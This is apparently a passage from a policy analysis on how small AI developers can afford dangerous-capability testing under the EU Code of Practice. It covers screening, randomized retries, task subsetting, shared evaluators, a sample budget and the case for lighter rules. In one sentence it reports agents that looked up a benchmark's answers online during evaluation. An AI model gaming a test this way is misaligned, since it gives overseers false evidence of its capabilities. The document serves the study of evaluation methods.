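A small team can start broadly and cheaply, then spend most of its money where the model comes close to a risk tier.

1. Collect existing evidence. The team looks for published tests of similar models and reuses those parts of its own earlier assessments that still apply.
2. Check the equipment. It runs an open model with a published score. If that model scores 30% in the team's set-up and 45% elsewhere, the team probably has a fault to fix.
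3. Screen all four specified risks with a small number of tasks, using good tools and no safeguards.
4. Retry a random sample of the failures with much larger budgets and different tools.
5. Test deeply wherever the result could plausibly reach a tier, with repeated runs, red-teaming and outside experts.
6. Record what it left untested and how this affects the decision.

The fourth step guards against the bias towards low scores. Suppose the provider in the ransomware scenario runs its model once on each of the 40 known flaws, at $5 per run, and the model exploits four. Under the rule described earlier, 12 or more would call for further testing. The provider picks ten of the 36 failures at random and retries them for $100 each. If the model could exploit eight or more of the 36 at that budget, a random ten would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. So if none of the ten retries succeeds,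 the provider has fairly good evidence that the model can exploit fewer than 12 flaws, at a total cost of $1,200. If three succeed, the model could probably exploit about 15, and the provider should go on to the fifth step.

Reading the records of failed attempts is just as useful. If the model exploits 8 of 40 flaws but 12 of the failures came from a crashed tool or a refusal, it succeeded in 8 of 28 valid attempts, or 29%, rather than the raw 20%. The team should repair the set-up and repeat those 12 attempts. A language model can do the first reading. Kapoor and colleagues used one, and it found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers on the internet. It also found a leak of answers that forced the researchers to discard one set of results.

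The team doesn't have to write all its software. Inspect, an open framework originally built by the UK AI Security Institute, runs tasks, supplies tools to the model and records the results. Epoch AI built its agent for the Erdős problems on Inspect and published the code. But a fault in shared software can affect every team that uses it. Kapoor and colleagues had to repair bugs in widely used packages. They also found that some services can deliver a compressed version of a model under the same name, which is another reason to do the second step first.

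### Choosing fewer tasks

For question-and-answer tests, a small selection of tasks often ranks models almost as well as the full set. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes one study that cut the computation for a large benchmark by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking. Another study reduced a test of 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%. This works because questions that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, don't help rank them.

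Evaluators save much less compute when they test agents. Using only tasks that earlier agents solved 30% to 70% of the time reduced the compute needed by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Evaluators can't remove as many tasks because each one is long and its result varies from run to run. For benchmarks in which the agent has to train a model, nobody has found a general way to reduce compute.

Benchmark tasks selected to rank models may be unsuitable for assessing danger. If a team removes every task that earlier models failed, it loses the tasks where a new model's first success would be the most important warning. The team should keep several of the hardest tasks and report them separately. It also needs to recalculate any threshold it set for the full benchmark, because a score of 50% on medium-difficulty tasks may not be equivalent to 50% on the full benchmark.

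### Sharing evaluators and results

Small developers can share the cost of preparing a test. Suppose specialists charge $90,000 to write a private set of biology tasks and $10,000 to run it on a model. Three developers would each pay $100,000 if they worked separately and $40,000 if they shared the tasks. The Code recognises the advantages of sharing methods and equipment.

Despite the savings, all three developers will miss whatever the specialists overlooked. Each could reserve a few days for someone else to do open-ended testing. They must also keep the evaluators independent, which under the Code means the evaluators must not depend financially on a provider.

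Laboratory trials remain expensive even when shared. If five developers split the $1.9 million, each would pay $380,000. A small developer will more often have to cite a published trial, report the uncertainty in its results, and show that its own model scores clearly below the models tested in the trial on the same biology benchmarks.

Published results are more useful when they include each task, answer and setting. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers, offers a common format called Every Eval Ever, with tools that convert records from Inspect and other frameworks. Developers should publish records in this format only for harmless tasks. Developers, evaluators and the AI Office should share records of successful attacks only through a restricted exchange.

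### A sample budget

The following hypothetical budget assumes that a developer has $250,000 and that its first screening suggested the model may be near the tier for cyber offence but well below the others.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for the four specified risks | 600 tasks × 2 attempts × $5 | $6,000 |
| Retries with larger budgets | 40 tasks × $100 | $4,000 |
| Repeated tests on known software flaws | 40 flaws × 5 attempts × $100 | $20,000 |
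| Cyber range | 20 runs × $200 | $4,000 |
| Two engineers for six weeks | 480 hours × $100 | $48,000 |
| Two red-teamers for one week | 80 hours × $200 | $16,000 |
| Specialists in biology and persuasion | 100 hours × $200 | $20,000 |
| Two outside evaluators for 20 business days | 320 hours × $200 | $64,000 |
| Isolated machines and access controls | Fixed sum | $15,000 |
| Reserve for unexpected results | Remainder | $53,000 |
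| **Total** | | **$250,000** |

People account for 59% of this budget and computing for about 14%. If open software saves each engineer two weeks, the developer saves $16,000, almost as much as it would by halving its computing costs. The reserve is large because the developer would need specialists it hasn't yet hired if a result in biology were surprising.

The budget does not cover a laboratory trial or a persuasion experiment. The developer should therefore state in the Model Report that nobody measured how much the model helps a beginner in a laboratory, or how much it changes people's opinions over weeks. The developer should also explain what it did about these gaps, such as widening its safety margin or keeping the parameters private so that it can still withdraw the model. A list of omissions that had no effect on the decision would be of little use to the AI Office.

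### Should small developers face lighter rules?

One argument for lighter rules is that fixed costs burden small companies more. The sample budget equals 0.25% of annual revenue for a company that earns $100 million and 25% for one that earns $1 million. A month of testing also delays a start-up that may have only one product. If these burdens keep new companies out, a few large ones will control the technology, and the Code lists concentration of power among the risks providers should consider.

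However, the danger of a model depends on what it can do and who can use it. A working exploit does the same damage however many people developed the model that wrote it. Small developers can also be close behind the leaders. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that models with public parameters trail the frontier by a few months to a year, and they find that such models offer the best performance for the price at low and medium cost. That makes them attractive to criminals as well as honest users. The Act accordingly gives no open-source exemption from the duties for models with systemic risk.

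The burden also looks smaller compared with the cost of training. Training a model at the EU threshold costs roughly $17 million, and the sample budget adds about 1.5% to that. The comparison is less reassuring for a company that spent all its money on training, but such a company could have budgeted for the tests from the start.

Some US state laws set AI developers' duties partly by revenue. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, reserves its strictest duties for frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue is a reasonable guide to what a company can pay but a poor guide to what its model can do, because a young company can release a very capable model before it has earned much.

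The Code's approach of reducing paperwork while keeping the standard of testing is therefore better, but it depends on help that the AI Office is not obliged to give. The Office could make it work by keeping a list of qualified evaluators, paying for private test sets that small developers can use, and lending them secure machines. The public would then pay for part of the evidence that protects it, and developers with little money would have less reason to stop testing at the first reassuring score.
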